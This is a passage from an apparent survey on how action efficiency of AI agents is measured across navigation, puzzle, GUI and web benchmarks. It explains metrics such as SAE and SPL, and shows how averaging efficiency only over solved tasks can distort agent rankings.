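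Searching creates a similar problem for measures of distance. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a lipstick that could be in any of several drawers. The shortest solution goes straight to the right drawer, so opening a wrong one brings the agent no closer by that measure. But it does rule out one drawer, and an agent that doesn't know where the lipstick is can't avoid some searching. Wang and Li therefore measure exploration separately, as the share of hidden, task-relevant facts that the agent's exploratory actions reveal. A benchmark can also include exploration in its reference length, as *ARC-AGI-3* does by counting the actions people need on their first attempt.

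### Forward moves in object navigation

Researchers in object navigation, where an agent searches a simulated home for an object such as a kettle, were already measuring wasted actions in 2021. The agent can move ahead, turn, look up or down, and declare that it has finished. The usual efficiency measure compared the length of the agent's path with the shortest path. Turning on the spot adds no length, so an agent could do it repeatedly without lowering its score.

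*Hierarchical Object-to-Zone Graph for Object Navigation* (2021) proposed "success weighted by action efficiency" (SAE) to close this gap:

SAE = average over all episodes of success × (forward moves ÷ all actions)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, and only forward moves count as useful because only they change the agent's location. *Unbiased Directed Object Attention Graph for Object Navigation* (2022) adopted the same metric.

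In one case from the 2021 results, success and SAE moved in opposite directions. An earlier navigation method, ORG, found its target in 66.4% of episodes and had an SAE of 25.4%. A version that kept adapting during the test succeeded slightly more often (67.3%) but had a lower SAE (23.1%). Dividing SAE by the success rate shows that forward moves fell from about 38% to 34% of the actions in successful episodes. The paper concludes that the adaptation helps agents find targets but takes extra actions. However, adding the same kind of adaptation to the paper's own method raised both success and SAE.

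The agent with the light switch would get an SAE of zero, because the formula multiplies by success. *ING-VP*'s action efficiency isn't multiplied by success, so a failed level can still score 100%.

SAE has a different weakness. It does not penalize detours. An agent that reaches an object with four forward moves and two turns has a forward share of 67%, while one that reaches the same object with 18 forward moves and two turns has a share of 90%. SAE also treats every turn as waste. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Stage Depth Enhanced Learning with Obstacle Map For Object Navigation*, point out that a well-timed turn is often essential and that a wrong one can make the agent lose sight of its target. In training, they count turns as part of the distance to the object, so a turn in the right direction earns a reward. Before the agent has found the object, they reward it for seeing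 new parts of the room.

### Moves that ruin a puzzle

A wasted move in object navigation uses up time, but in some puzzles a single legal move can make the task unsolvable. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 114 levels in six puzzle games, two of which have such dead ends. It groups the levels into 16 objectives, each covering one game at one difficulty. All but one of the objectives have three to ten levels, which the agent has to solve in order. The agent has 60 minutes for each objective.

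The agent sees screenshots and plays with clicks, drags and key presses. It gets no manual and isn't told when it has reached a dead end, so it has to notice this from the board and restart the level itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models and four specialized in operating graphical interfaces. Each agent attempted every objective once. One human player solved all 16 objectives. GPT-6-Astra had the highest strict success rate, averaged over the six games, at 91.7%, followed by GPT-6-Sol at 82.8% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 71.1%. The other general-purpose models scored between 33.9% and 56.7%, and the specialized models completed no objectives.

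In a second setting, the general-purpose models could also write code, for example to search for a solution, and six of the ten scored higher. Because code can solve the puzzle for the model, Zhang and colleagues use the setting without code to measure how well the models solve puzzles by sight. The results below are from that setting unless stated otherwise.

The clearest dead ends occur in Bolt Unscrew. Screws hold boards in place, and the player removes a board by moving its screws into free holes. If a move releases no board, the screw takes up a hole that later moves may need. Once every hole is full and no screw can move, the level is lost.

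On the first hard level, an agent removed four boards in three moves and had two free holes left, the same as in a known solution. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled its remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed the same path and got stuck at the same point in 10 of 12 retries.

Across all retries, agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and 55 (75%) filled that hole and ended the level. All 55 were legal and changed the state. In 28 cases, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would release a board, so many of the 55 were misjudgments rather than misplaced clicks. The rate is probably lower in ordinary play, because Zhang and colleagues took the retries from levels the agent had already failed.

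A player who reaches a dead end can still solve the level after restarting. The human reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, a higher share than the agents (173 of 439, with and without code), but restarted with a better plan and eventually solved every level. Even with code, no agent solved more than four of the eight hard levels.

Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 dead ends for five minutes each to find out why agents did not recover in the same way. It got back to a playable board in only 8 runs. In 16 runs, it attributed the problem to its own clicks at some point or kept trying other targets. When the researchers added a truthful message that the puzzle could not be completed from that position, it recovered in 23 runs.

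However, recovery did not lead to a solution. Across the main experiment and a follow-up with two more models, agents completed none of the 153 levels they took over at a dead end. In the main experiment, agents recovered after a hint in 45 runs, but in 34 of them they reached another dead end within the five-minute limit. That limit may be too short for some hard levels, but in most of these runs the agents failed because they repeated the mistake.

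A card that explained each game raised the share of rules GPT-5.6-Sol could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised level completion only from 50% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes and overlook the later options it eliminates.

### Moves that go in circles

Maze Paint has no dead ends, so agents fail in a different way. Each swipe sends a ball sliding through a maze, and the ball paints the cells it crosses. At first, almost every move paints new cells. Later, the ball often has to slide over painted cells to reach the remaining ones, and agents can get lost.

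In the last fifth of the board, 15% of valid moves in unsolved attempts painted new cells, and 30% returned to an earlier state, with the ball in the same place and the same cells painted. In solved attempts, the figures were 50% and 6%. The remaining moves, 55% in unsolved attempts and 44% in solved ones, led to a new state without painting anything. Some of these were needed to reach the last cells, so a move that paints nothing is not always a mistake.

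Zhang and colleagues caution that the solved and unsolved attempts were not equally difficult. Harder boards could cause both more circling and more failures, in which case the circling would not explain the failures. The unsolved attempts also contain only 460 of the 4,440 valid moves, counted over all stages of the board.

The study's appendix gives the figures for each agent, based on three episodes per agent, one at each difficulty:

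| Agent | Levels completed | Valid moves (of all attempted) | Moves that paint new cells (of valid moves) | Revisited states (of all observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | **100.0%** | **100.0%** | **79.2%** | **1.0%** |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.7% | 96.2% | 64.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 90.0% | 99.4% | 76.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 83.3% | 84.0% | 60.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.7% | 96.2% | 78.5% | 6.0% |
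| GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 56.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi-k3 | 53.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 71.7% | 61.2% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43.3% | 96.0% | 70.3% | 7.1% |

Every valid move slides the ball, so the share of valid moves is effectively the share of moves that change the state. GPT-6-Astra leads on every measure, but the ranking of the other models depends on the measure. GLM-5.3-Flash changed the state with 96.0% of its moves but completed the fewest levels because it played slowly and ran out of time. GPT-5.6-Luna wasted almost half of its moves and still completed 66.7% of levels.

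The share of valid moves that paint new cells tracks completion even less closely than the share of moves that are valid. The rank correlation with completion, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, is about 0.3 for moves that paint new cells and 0.7 for valid moves, though both figures are rough because there were only ten agents. Kimi-k3 painted new cells with 75.0% of its valid moves and completed 53.3% of levels, while GPT-5.6-Sol painted new cells with 64.9% and completed 96.7%. Kimi-k3's share was probably higher because the two played different boards. It solved only 30% of the medium and hard levels, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol solved all but one, and harder boards require more moves over painted cells.

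The revisit rates mostly duplicate the data on valid moves. The number of observed states equals the number of attempted moves plus one starting state per attempt, so a swipe that leaves the ball in place seems to count as a revisit. If so, invalid swipes account for about 80% of the revisits in the table.

Revisits can also be part of a successful search. A human and GPT-6-Astra both solved the hardest level of Nut and Bolt, a sorting puzzle, but the human returned to earlier states 115 times and restarted 17 times, while GPT-6-Astra revisited four states and never restarted.

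### Correct steps and finished tasks

Scoring each action as right or wrong would count flipping a switch for no reason as wrong, but a model can still choose more correct actions than another and finish fewer tasks.

AndroidDaily measures both. Its static part contains 3,146 single actions. The model has to predict the next action, and the score is the share of predictions that match an accepted answer. In the end-to-end part, the model carries out 235 tasks in real apps, and a language model judges whether it completed them. The developers of Step-GUI compared their 8B model with UI-TARS-1.5, another model for operating interfaces:

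| Model | Correct single actions | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step-GUI-8B | **89.91%** | 52.50% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 67.69% | **56.64%** |

The difference is about ten completed tasks and could be due to chance. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* also gives a figure of 65.06% for the 8B model after its last round of training, which would put it ahead of UI-TARS-1.5. The results therefore don't establish that Step-GUI-8B is worse at whole tasks, but they do show that a 22-point lead on single actions can disappear when the models carry out whole tasks.

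The two scores are only loosely connected. UI-TARS-1.5 finished more than half of its tasks, although its accuracy in the static test was only 67.69%. If every step had the same chance of being correct and any error ruined the task, it would finish a ten-step task only about 2% of the time (0.6769¹⁰), and Step-GUI-8B about 35%. Many actions that the static test counts as wrong must therefore do little harm, either because they belong to another workable route or because the agent can correct them when it sees the result.

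The scores for each action type support this. The two models scored similarly on clicks (88.4% and 84.4%). On an action called INFO, Step-GUI-8B scored 86.0%, and every model from another developer scored zero. Those models may not use INFO in the expected form, which would matter much less in a real app than in a comparison with fixed answers.

The static test may also fail to reveal weaknesses. Each question requires only one action, so a mistake does not affect the next question. In a real app, a mistake can take the agent to an unfamiliar screen, and it then has to find its way back.

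Step-level scores can mislead even if every judgment is correct and the agent acts on its own. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and measured its per-action accuracy, the share of its actions that lie on a shortest route from its current position. One maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. Per-action accuracy was higher with the key than without it (76.0% versus 74.3%), but the success rate was lower (71.4% versus 75.5%). Both differences are small for 100 pairs of runs and may be due to chance.

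In a maze, an agent with higher accuracy can fail where a less accurate one succeeds. In their main tests, Arghal and colleagues stop a run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, partly to filter out agents that move back and forth. Suppose the shortest route has 20 steps, so the limit is 30. Agent F makes 24 correct moves and 6 steps away from the goal. Its accuracy is 80%, but it fails because it has advanced only 18 steps overall. Agent G makes 20 correct moves and walks into walls 8 times. Its accuracy is 71%, but it reaches the goal after 28 actions. A collision uses one action, while a step in the wrong direction uses two because the agent also has to come back.

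### Using action measures for diagnosis

These measures are poor substitutes for a completion score, but they can show why an agent fails and what its developers could change. Wang and Li used several of them together on 588 episodes in which 15 models moved objects in text descriptions of tabletops and homes. The executability rate is the share of actions that the current state allows. The redundancy rate is the share of actions that needlessly repeat an earlier one.

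| Model and setting | Executable | Redundant | Hidden facts revealed | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, tabletop | 93.6% | 47.7% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5, tabletop | 97.4% | 12.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, indoor | 98.3% | 10.9% | 32.7% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, indoor | 96.9% | 13.2% | 40.7% | 80.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's actions on the tabletop were executable, but almost half were needless repetitions, and it reached the 100-step limit in 52.6% of episodes. It seems to need a better record of what it has already tried. Indoors, Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly better executability and redundancy rates than Claude Opus 4.7 but succeeded about half as often. It took fewer steps on average (35.9, compared with 44.5 for Claude) and revealed fewer hidden facts, which suggests that it stopped searching too early and that reducing repetition further would do little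 to help it.

Some measures are better for telling hard scenes from easy ones, and others for comparing models. The executability rate was the best indicator of which tabletop scenes were hard (a correlation of 0.69 with success), and the redundancy rate was the best indicator for indoor scenes (−0.71). For comparing models on the same scene, the facts revealed and the reduction in remaining distance were more informative, with median correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. The correlation for distance is partly built in, since an agent can't succeed without reducing the distance to zero.

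Developers can act on such findings by changing the software around a model. *EMHO* (2026) describes agents that keep turning or reversing even though every action is valid. Its software detects this pattern from the recent history, alerts the agent, and prompts it to try a different strategy. When a plan for grasping an object fails, the software requires the next plan to differ meaningfully, such as by using a new grasp point.

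*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether each step in a computer task makes progress on a subgoal. Its 305 tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Human annotators labeled steps from recorded runs, and the researchers used these labels to test language models as judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, then scored the 14 models being compared.

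Even progress toward a subgoal is a poor predictor of finished tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress in 80.0% of the steps that counted but completed 32.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Luna made progress in 77.7% and completed 74.4%. The measure leaves out how much work remains when the agent stops, so an agent that takes four good steps and then quits scores 100%. Qwen completed 54.9% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

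The measure also leaves out steps that target no subgoal. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 consecutive steps unrelated to its goal, though it eventually completed every subgoal. Those steps would not lower its progress rate of 86.5%, so a developer looking for this kind of waste has to count them separately.

Breaking the results down by type of action makes them more useful. MiniMax M3 made progress with 78.2% of its keyboard actions but only 39.0% of its clicks, and recordings show it missing buttons it tried to click. Its developers would gain more from improving its click accuracy than its typing. Other models continue too long on impossible subgoals, where Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 39.8 steps and Claude Opus 5 took 9.5.

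Small differences in these progress rates may come from the judge. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the human labels, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.3 for recognizing when a step completed a subgoal but only 74.7 for recognizing progress, where a second human scored 94.1. Wang and colleagues note that progress can be a matter of opinion, for example when a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

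## What goes wrong when efficiency is measured only on solved tasks

When efficiency is averaged only over solved tasks, each model's average covers a different set of tasks. A weak model solves mostly easy tasks, and if agents take more direct routes on easy tasks, the weak model's average can be higher than a better model's.

### How the mix of solved tasks changes the average

Suppose a benchmark has ten short tasks, each with a reference length of 12 actions, and ten long tasks, each with a reference length of 40. Agent H solves all 20. Agent J solves nine short tasks and one long one, and takes more actions than Agent H on both kinds.

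| | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks solved | **10 of 10** | 9 of 10 |
| Actions per solved short task | **15** | 16 |
| Path efficiency on short tasks | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Long tasks solved | **10 of 10** | 1 of 10 |
| Actions per solved long task | **80** | 100 |
| Path efficiency on long tasks | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Success-only efficiency | 0.65 | **0.715** |

Agent H's average is (10 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.50) ÷ 20 = 0.65, and Agent J's is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.40) ÷ 10 = 0.715. Agent J has the higher average although it is worse in every other row. Long tasks make up half of Agent H's average but only a tenth of Agent J's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In general:

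success-only efficiency = sum over task groups of (the group's share of the agent's solved tasks × the agent's path efficiency in that group)

The shares depend on which tasks the agent fails, so an agent can raise its score by failing more tasks. If Agent J also failed its one long task, its success-only efficiency would rise from 0.715 to 0.75.

The effect can also favor the stronger agent. Suppose an agent wastes two actions on every task, for example by closing a pop-up window and checking the result. Its path efficiency is 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86, on a task that needs 12 actions, and 40 ÷ 42, or 0.95, on one that needs 40. Such an agent gets a higher average by solving more long tasks. Readers need to know how efficiency changes with task length on a benchmark to tell which agents the average favors.

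### Sliding puzzles with known shortest solutions

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from tests of seven models on 4×4 boards. Each board has numbered tiles, one blank space and up to three blocked cells. A move swaps the blank with a neighboring tile. The model is given the starting board and the goal, and must write the full list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback on any move. The test is therefore not strictly interactive, but its success and efficiency scores work as they do in an interactive benchmark.

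The main set has 320 boards, 20 for each combination of shortest-solution length (10, 20, 30 or 40 moves) and number of blocked cells (zero to three). Every model attempted each board three times, which gives 960 plans per model.

Cheng and Ling can prove that their reference lengths are the shortest possible. They add up the number of steps from each tile's current cell to its goal cell. A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it lowers this total by at most 1, and no solution can have fewer moves than the starting total. To build a board, they start from the solved position and make moves that each raise the total by exactly 1. Reversing these moves gives a solution as long as the total, so no shorter one exists. This method produces only boards that a player can solve without moving a tile away from its goal, so the models might do worse on sliding puzzles in general.

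The study divides performance into three factors:

- execution reliability = plans with only legal moves ÷ all plans
- planning coordination = plans that end at the goal ÷ plans with only legal moves
- action economy = average path efficiency of the plans that end at the goal

A plan that passes through the goal and then continues counts as a failure. The strict success rate is the share of plans that are legal multiplied by the share of legal plans that reach the goal. Multiplying that rate by economy gives a joint score. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 95.2% of plans were legal and 63.0% of those reached the goal, so 60.0% of all its plans succeeded. Its economy was 0.629, which gives a joint score of 0.377.

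| Model | Legal plans | Reached the goal (of legal plans) | Completed (of all plans) | Economy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Sol 5.6 | 98.3% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 0.541 | 0.456 |
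| Luna 5.6 | 95.2% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 |

Luna and Haiku have higher economy than Sol and Sonnet but complete far fewer plans. The difference in economy is too large to be chance. Luna's completed plans were on average 19.1 moves longer than the shortest solution (95% interval 17.9 to 20.3), and Sol's were 28.4 moves longer (27.5 to 29.4). Most of the weaker models' failed plans broke no rules. Across all models, 1,004 of the 1,116 failed plans (90%) contained only legal moves but ended somewhere other than the goal.

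Part of the advantage comes from the mix of boards. The shortest solution averages 25 moves over all boards, but 21.9 over the plans Luna completed and 21.4 over those Haiku completed. Boards with short solutions also allow higher economy. Sol's economy was 0.710 on boards with a 10-move solution and 0.350 on those with a 40-move solution.

If Sol's economy falls evenly between those two lengths, it drops by about 0.012 for each extra move in the shortest solution. The shortest solutions for the boards Sol completed average at most about 25 moves, roughly three more than for Luna's, which would account for a difference of up to 0.04. The actual difference is 0.07, so by this rough estimate board length explains at most about half of it. Consistent with this, Luna and Haiku had higher economy than Sol and Sonnet at each of the four lengths.

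That doesn't prove that Luna plans more efficiently than Sol. Boards of equal length can still differ in difficulty, and Luna may have solved the easier ones. Selection can also skew the results for a single board. If indirect plans are more likely to miss the goal, a model that often goes wrong partway will complete mainly its most direct plans. Sol may also complete some of its indirect plans, which would lower its average efficiency. Breaking the results down by length can't distinguish this effect from better planning.

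This problem doesn't affect the three strongest models, because each completed all 960 plans and their averages cover the same boards. They have the same strict success rate but differ in economy. Astra found a shortest solution in 26.7% of its plans, Fable in 24.0% and Opus in 10.1%. All three became less economical on the longest boards. For example, Astra's economy fell from 0.820 at 30 moves to 0.630 at 40. Success-only efficiency is therefore most reliable for comparing models that solve everything.

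Economy is least reliable when models solve few tasks. Cheng and Ling also tested the models on 80 harder boards, which had two or three blocked cells and shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. Luna completed 24 of 240 plans and Sol completed 154. Dividing the joint scores by the completion rates gives an economy of about 0.29 for Luna and 0.24 for Sol. A ranking by economy would therefore put Luna ahead based on only the tenth of its plans that it completed.

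### Web and phone agents

In real software, the reference length is usually a person's step count, and the selection effect is harder to isolate. The 2025 paper *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The paper reports the average ratio of an agent's steps to a person's on solved tasks. Of the six agents tested, OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate (61.3%) but took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. The other five took about as many steps as a person, although four of them solved only about 30% of the tasks.

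The paper's explanation is that Operator explored websites extensively, while the others committed to one strategy and often got stuck. But the comparison also has a selection effect. The benchmark groups tasks by the number of steps a person needs, and the average success rate fell 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and another 15.4 from medium to hard. The weaker agents' ratios therefore come mostly from short tasks.

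The agents also had different step limits, which affected which tasks counted as successes. Three of them had to stop after 25 steps, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. On a task that takes a person 11 steps, an agent with a 25-step limit cannot have a ratio above 2.3. If it needs 40 steps to succeed, the benchmark records a failure and leaves the run out of the efficiency average. The limits may explain some of the gap between Operator and the other agents.

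Feng and colleagues tested 19 agents on their 557 phone tasks, with the same limit for every agent. Four of the agents had extra training in operating graphical interfaces. The table shows six of the 19. Short tasks take a person at most 5 steps, medium tasks 6–10, and long tasks 11 or more. The numbers of solved tasks are calculated from each group's success rate. "Overhead" is again the ratio of the agent's steps to the person's.

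| Agent | Strict success | Solved tasks (short / medium / long) | Overhead on solved tasks | Actions per task, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | **50.3%** | 166 / 76 / 38 | 1.98 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.9% | 159 / 74 / 45 | 1.69 | **10.8** |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 108 / 36 / 18 | **1.56** | 10.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (specialized) | 22.6% | 85 / 32 / 9 | 1.67 | 24.8 |
| AgentCPM-GUI (specialized) | 10.1% | 48 / 8 / 0 | 1.71 | 24.8 |
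| V-Droid (specialized) | 9.9% | 43 / 11 / 1 | 4.60 | 33.3 |

UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI have lower overhead than Claude Opus 4.7, but they solved only 126 and 56 tasks, while Claude solved 280. Short tasks make up 86% of AgentCPM-GUI's successes and 59% of Claude's. Overhead also excludes the actions spent on failed tasks. UI-TARS used up its 50-step budget on 226 tasks and AgentCPM-GUI on 242, without solving any of them. Dividing all actions by the number of solved tasks gives about 28 actions per success for Claude, 110 for UI-TARS and 247 for AgentCPM-GUI.

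More accurate agents tend to be more efficient, but the relation is weakest when efficiency is measured by overhead. Across the 19 agents, the strict success rate correlates with overhead at −0.46, with the average number of actions over all tasks at −0.67, and with the number of runs that used up the budget at −0.71. Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation with overhead to the specialized agents, which are quick on the few tasks they solve.

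That is true of UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI but not of the other two specialized agents. V-Droid has the highest overhead of all 19, even though most of the tasks it solved were short, and MobileAgent-v3.5 is close to the average at 2.02. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, has the lowest overhead. With only 19 agents, the differences between the correlations are also uncertain.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes failed tasks in its efficiency measure. It has 2,910 short tasks that each test one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and it reports the share of all tasks that an agent solves in no more steps than a person. An agent therefore can't raise its score by failing hard tasks.

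They also report how long a person took on the tasks each agent solved, which shows the selection effect directly. The recordings come from one person, so these times differ between agents only because the sets of solved tasks differ. The results below are for agents that see only screenshots and act by giving screen coordinates. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Solved | Solved within human steps (of all tasks) | Solved within human steps (of solved tasks) | Person's average time on solved tasks |
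|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **85.4%** | **65.0%** | 76% | 4.3 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 48.1% | 57% | 4.2 s |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 60.2% | **78%** | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 47.3% | 75% | 3.1 s |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 29.3% | 58% | 2.9 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 19.0% | 39% | 3.3 s |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 12.6% | 9.0% | 71% | 2.4 s |

The person averaged 4.8 seconds over the whole benchmark but 2.4 seconds on the tasks UI-TARS solved. UI-TARS looks more efficient than GPT-5.4 on solved tasks alone, because it finished 71% of them within the human step count and GPT-5.4 finished 57%. Over all tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 48.1% within that count and UI-TARS solved 9.0%. The ratios of agent time to human time are similarly misleading. UI-TARS took 6.5 times as long as the person and Gemini 3 Flash 6.4 times, but Gemini's ratio covers almost seven times as many tasks.

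The drawback of this measure is that it depends on a cutoff. Half of the tasks take a person at most two steps, so one extra click can put an agent over the limit. GPT-5.4 mini leads GPT-5.4 by 60.2% to 48.1% when the limit is the human step count, but trails slightly, 68.9% to 69.5%, when the limit is doubled.

### Fairer comparisons and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that all of them solved. *AgentLens* (2026) does this for coding agents. It scores the quality of successful runs, not their length, but averaging quality over solved tasks could introduce the same selection effect. When the comparison was limited to the 22 of 47 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, the ranking did not change. Quality was also uncorrelated with task difficulty (a correlation of 0.00), so the mix of solved tasks had little influence on the scores.

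This remedy discards more than half of the tasks, and *AgentLens* acknowledges that the shared tasks may not cover the full range of difficulty. The loss grows as more agents are compared and as the weakest agent solves fewer tasks. On Feng and colleagues' benchmark, only two of the 557 tasks (0.36%) were solved by every agent. AgentCPM-GUI solved no long tasks, so no shared set that includes this agent can contain one.

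Comparing agents two at a time keeps more tasks than comparing them all at once. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved about half of the benchmark, so there could be more than 200 tasks that both solved. But every pair has its own task set, so the results may not combine into a ranking. For instance, one agent can beat a second and the second can beat a third, while the third beats the first.

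When two agents have solved some of the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task and then average the differences. Both agents have the same reference length on each task, so differences in task length don't add noise. If the agents attempted each task several times, evaluators should first average within each task. Otherwise, a task that one agent solved three times and the other solved once would have more weight in the first agent's average. The comparison still excludes failed attempts, so an agent that finishes only its most direct attempts has an advantage.

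Comparing an agent's solution with a reference solution is a necessary first step, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. In the example with Agents H and J, every ratio uses the correct reference length for its task, and the worse agent still comes out ahead. *InteractiveWorld*, a benchmark for assistants that guide a simulated person through physical tasks, has a careful protocol for this comparison. The protocol includes only episodes that meet every requirement, and compares each with the shortest legal solution to the same task. It stops counting at the first action after which all requirements are met and stay met, so an assistant gets no credit for briefly reaching the goal and then undoing it.

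The protocol also keeps efficiency separate from the strict success and completion rates, but its efficiency figures still need the number of solved tasks beside them. Kimi K3 matched the shortest solution exactly when finding lost objects, with a ratio of 1.00, but it solved only three of the 20 tasks in that category (15%). Claude Fable 5.1 used 6.75 times the necessary actions when helping blind or low-vision users, but that figure comes from six tasks, and one very long run could account for much of it. Two models solved none of the 20 step-by-step guidance tasks, so they have no ratio there. The number of solved tasks is easy to print, and without it a reader can't tell a reliable average from three lucky runs.

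Evaluators who want to keep all solved tasks can group them by reference length and report each group separately. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) does this for a system that adds memory and self-reflection to a language agent:

| Task length | Success, original agent | Success, full system | Steps when successful, original agent | Steps when successful, full system |
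|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 33.0% | **73.9%** | 11.8 | **9.8** |
| Medium | **11.9%** | 9.0% | **20.8** | 26.7 |
| Long | 25.9% | **39.7%** | 37.4 | **31.9** |
| Overall | 24.0% | **43.2%** | 24.5 | **19.3** |

With the additions, the agent solved slightly fewer medium tasks and needed more steps for those it solved, although it appeared both more successful and more efficient overall. The overall step count is also hard to interpret because the full system's largest gain in success was on short tasks, which need few steps.

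Grouping tasks by length leaves fewer in each group, and tasks within a group can still differ in difficulty, as on the sliding-puzzle boards. It also produces several scores, while a ranking needs one. Evaluators can average the group scores using the same weights for every agent, such as each group's share of the benchmark. With equal weights for short and long tasks, Agent H scores 0.65 and Agent J scores 0.575, which restores the right order. But this average can't be computed for an agent that solved nothing in one of the groups, as happened with AgentCPM-GUI on long phone tasks.

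None of these remedies counts the actions that agents spend on failed tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, three of the six agents, including Operator, took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on solved ones. An average over all episodes includes these actions, but it also rewards agents for giving up early. Doubao-Seed-1.8 averaged 9.7 actions per task, the fewest of the 19 phone agents, and solved 32.1% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about one more action and solved 49.9%. Evaluators should therefore report this average beside the strict success rate, or use a joint score, which doesn't reward giving up early.

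## How success and efficiency are combined in one score

A joint score gives zero for a failed task and more credit for a task solved in fewer actions. Designers must choose how much credit to deduct for extra actions, and that choice can change which agent ranks first.

### Success weighted by path length

The standard joint score comes from robot navigation, where an agent has to reach a place or an object, usually in a simulated building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, published the recommendations of a working group that wanted one main measure for the field. The group chose success weighted by path length (SPL):

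SPL = average over all episodes of success × (shortest length ÷ the larger of shortest length and actual length)

Success is 1 or 0, and both lengths are measured along routes around obstacles. To succeed, the agent has to stop close to the goal and signal that it has finished, so an agent that passes the goal without stopping gets zero. Dividing by the larger of the two lengths caps the score at 1, which an agent could otherwise exceed by stopping at the near edge of the goal area.

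Failed episodes add nothing to SPL, so it equals the strict success rate multiplied by success-only efficiency (with the cap). Cheng and Ling used the same product for sliding puzzles. SPL ranks Agents H and J from the previous section correctly. Agent H solved every task and scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65, while Agent J solved half of them and scores 0.5 × 0.715 = 0.36. Failing its one long task would now lower Agent J's score instead of raising it.

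The product also fixes how much efficiency counts relative to success. In examples from Anderson and colleagues, an agent that solves half of its tasks by the shortest route has an SPL of 0.5, as does one that solves every task but travels twice the shortest distance. An agent that solves half and travels twice the shortest distance has an SPL of 0.25. Doubling the length of every path therefore lowers the score as much as failing half of the tasks. Someone waiting for a delivery robot would probably not weigh the two equally, since a robot that always arrives late is more useful than one that arrives on time but fails half of its deliveries.

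Anderson and colleagues call SPL stringent and expect 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings. They suggest measuring people's SPL on each dataset to establish what a good score is, and reporting other figures alongside SPL, such as collisions and the robot's energy use.

### Changing the cost of extra actions

Raising path efficiency to a power k changes the exchange rate:

joint score = average over all episodes of success × (path efficiency)^k

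A solution that takes twice the reference length gets half credit if k is 1, a quarter if k is 2 and an eighth if k is 3. If k is 0, extra actions don't reduce credit, and the joint score is the strict success rate. The table shows the results for the three agents from the first section, which solved 50%, 30% and 10% of their tasks with path efficiencies of 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00.

| Agent | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
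|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.50** | **0.25** | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.133** | 0.089 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | **0.100** |

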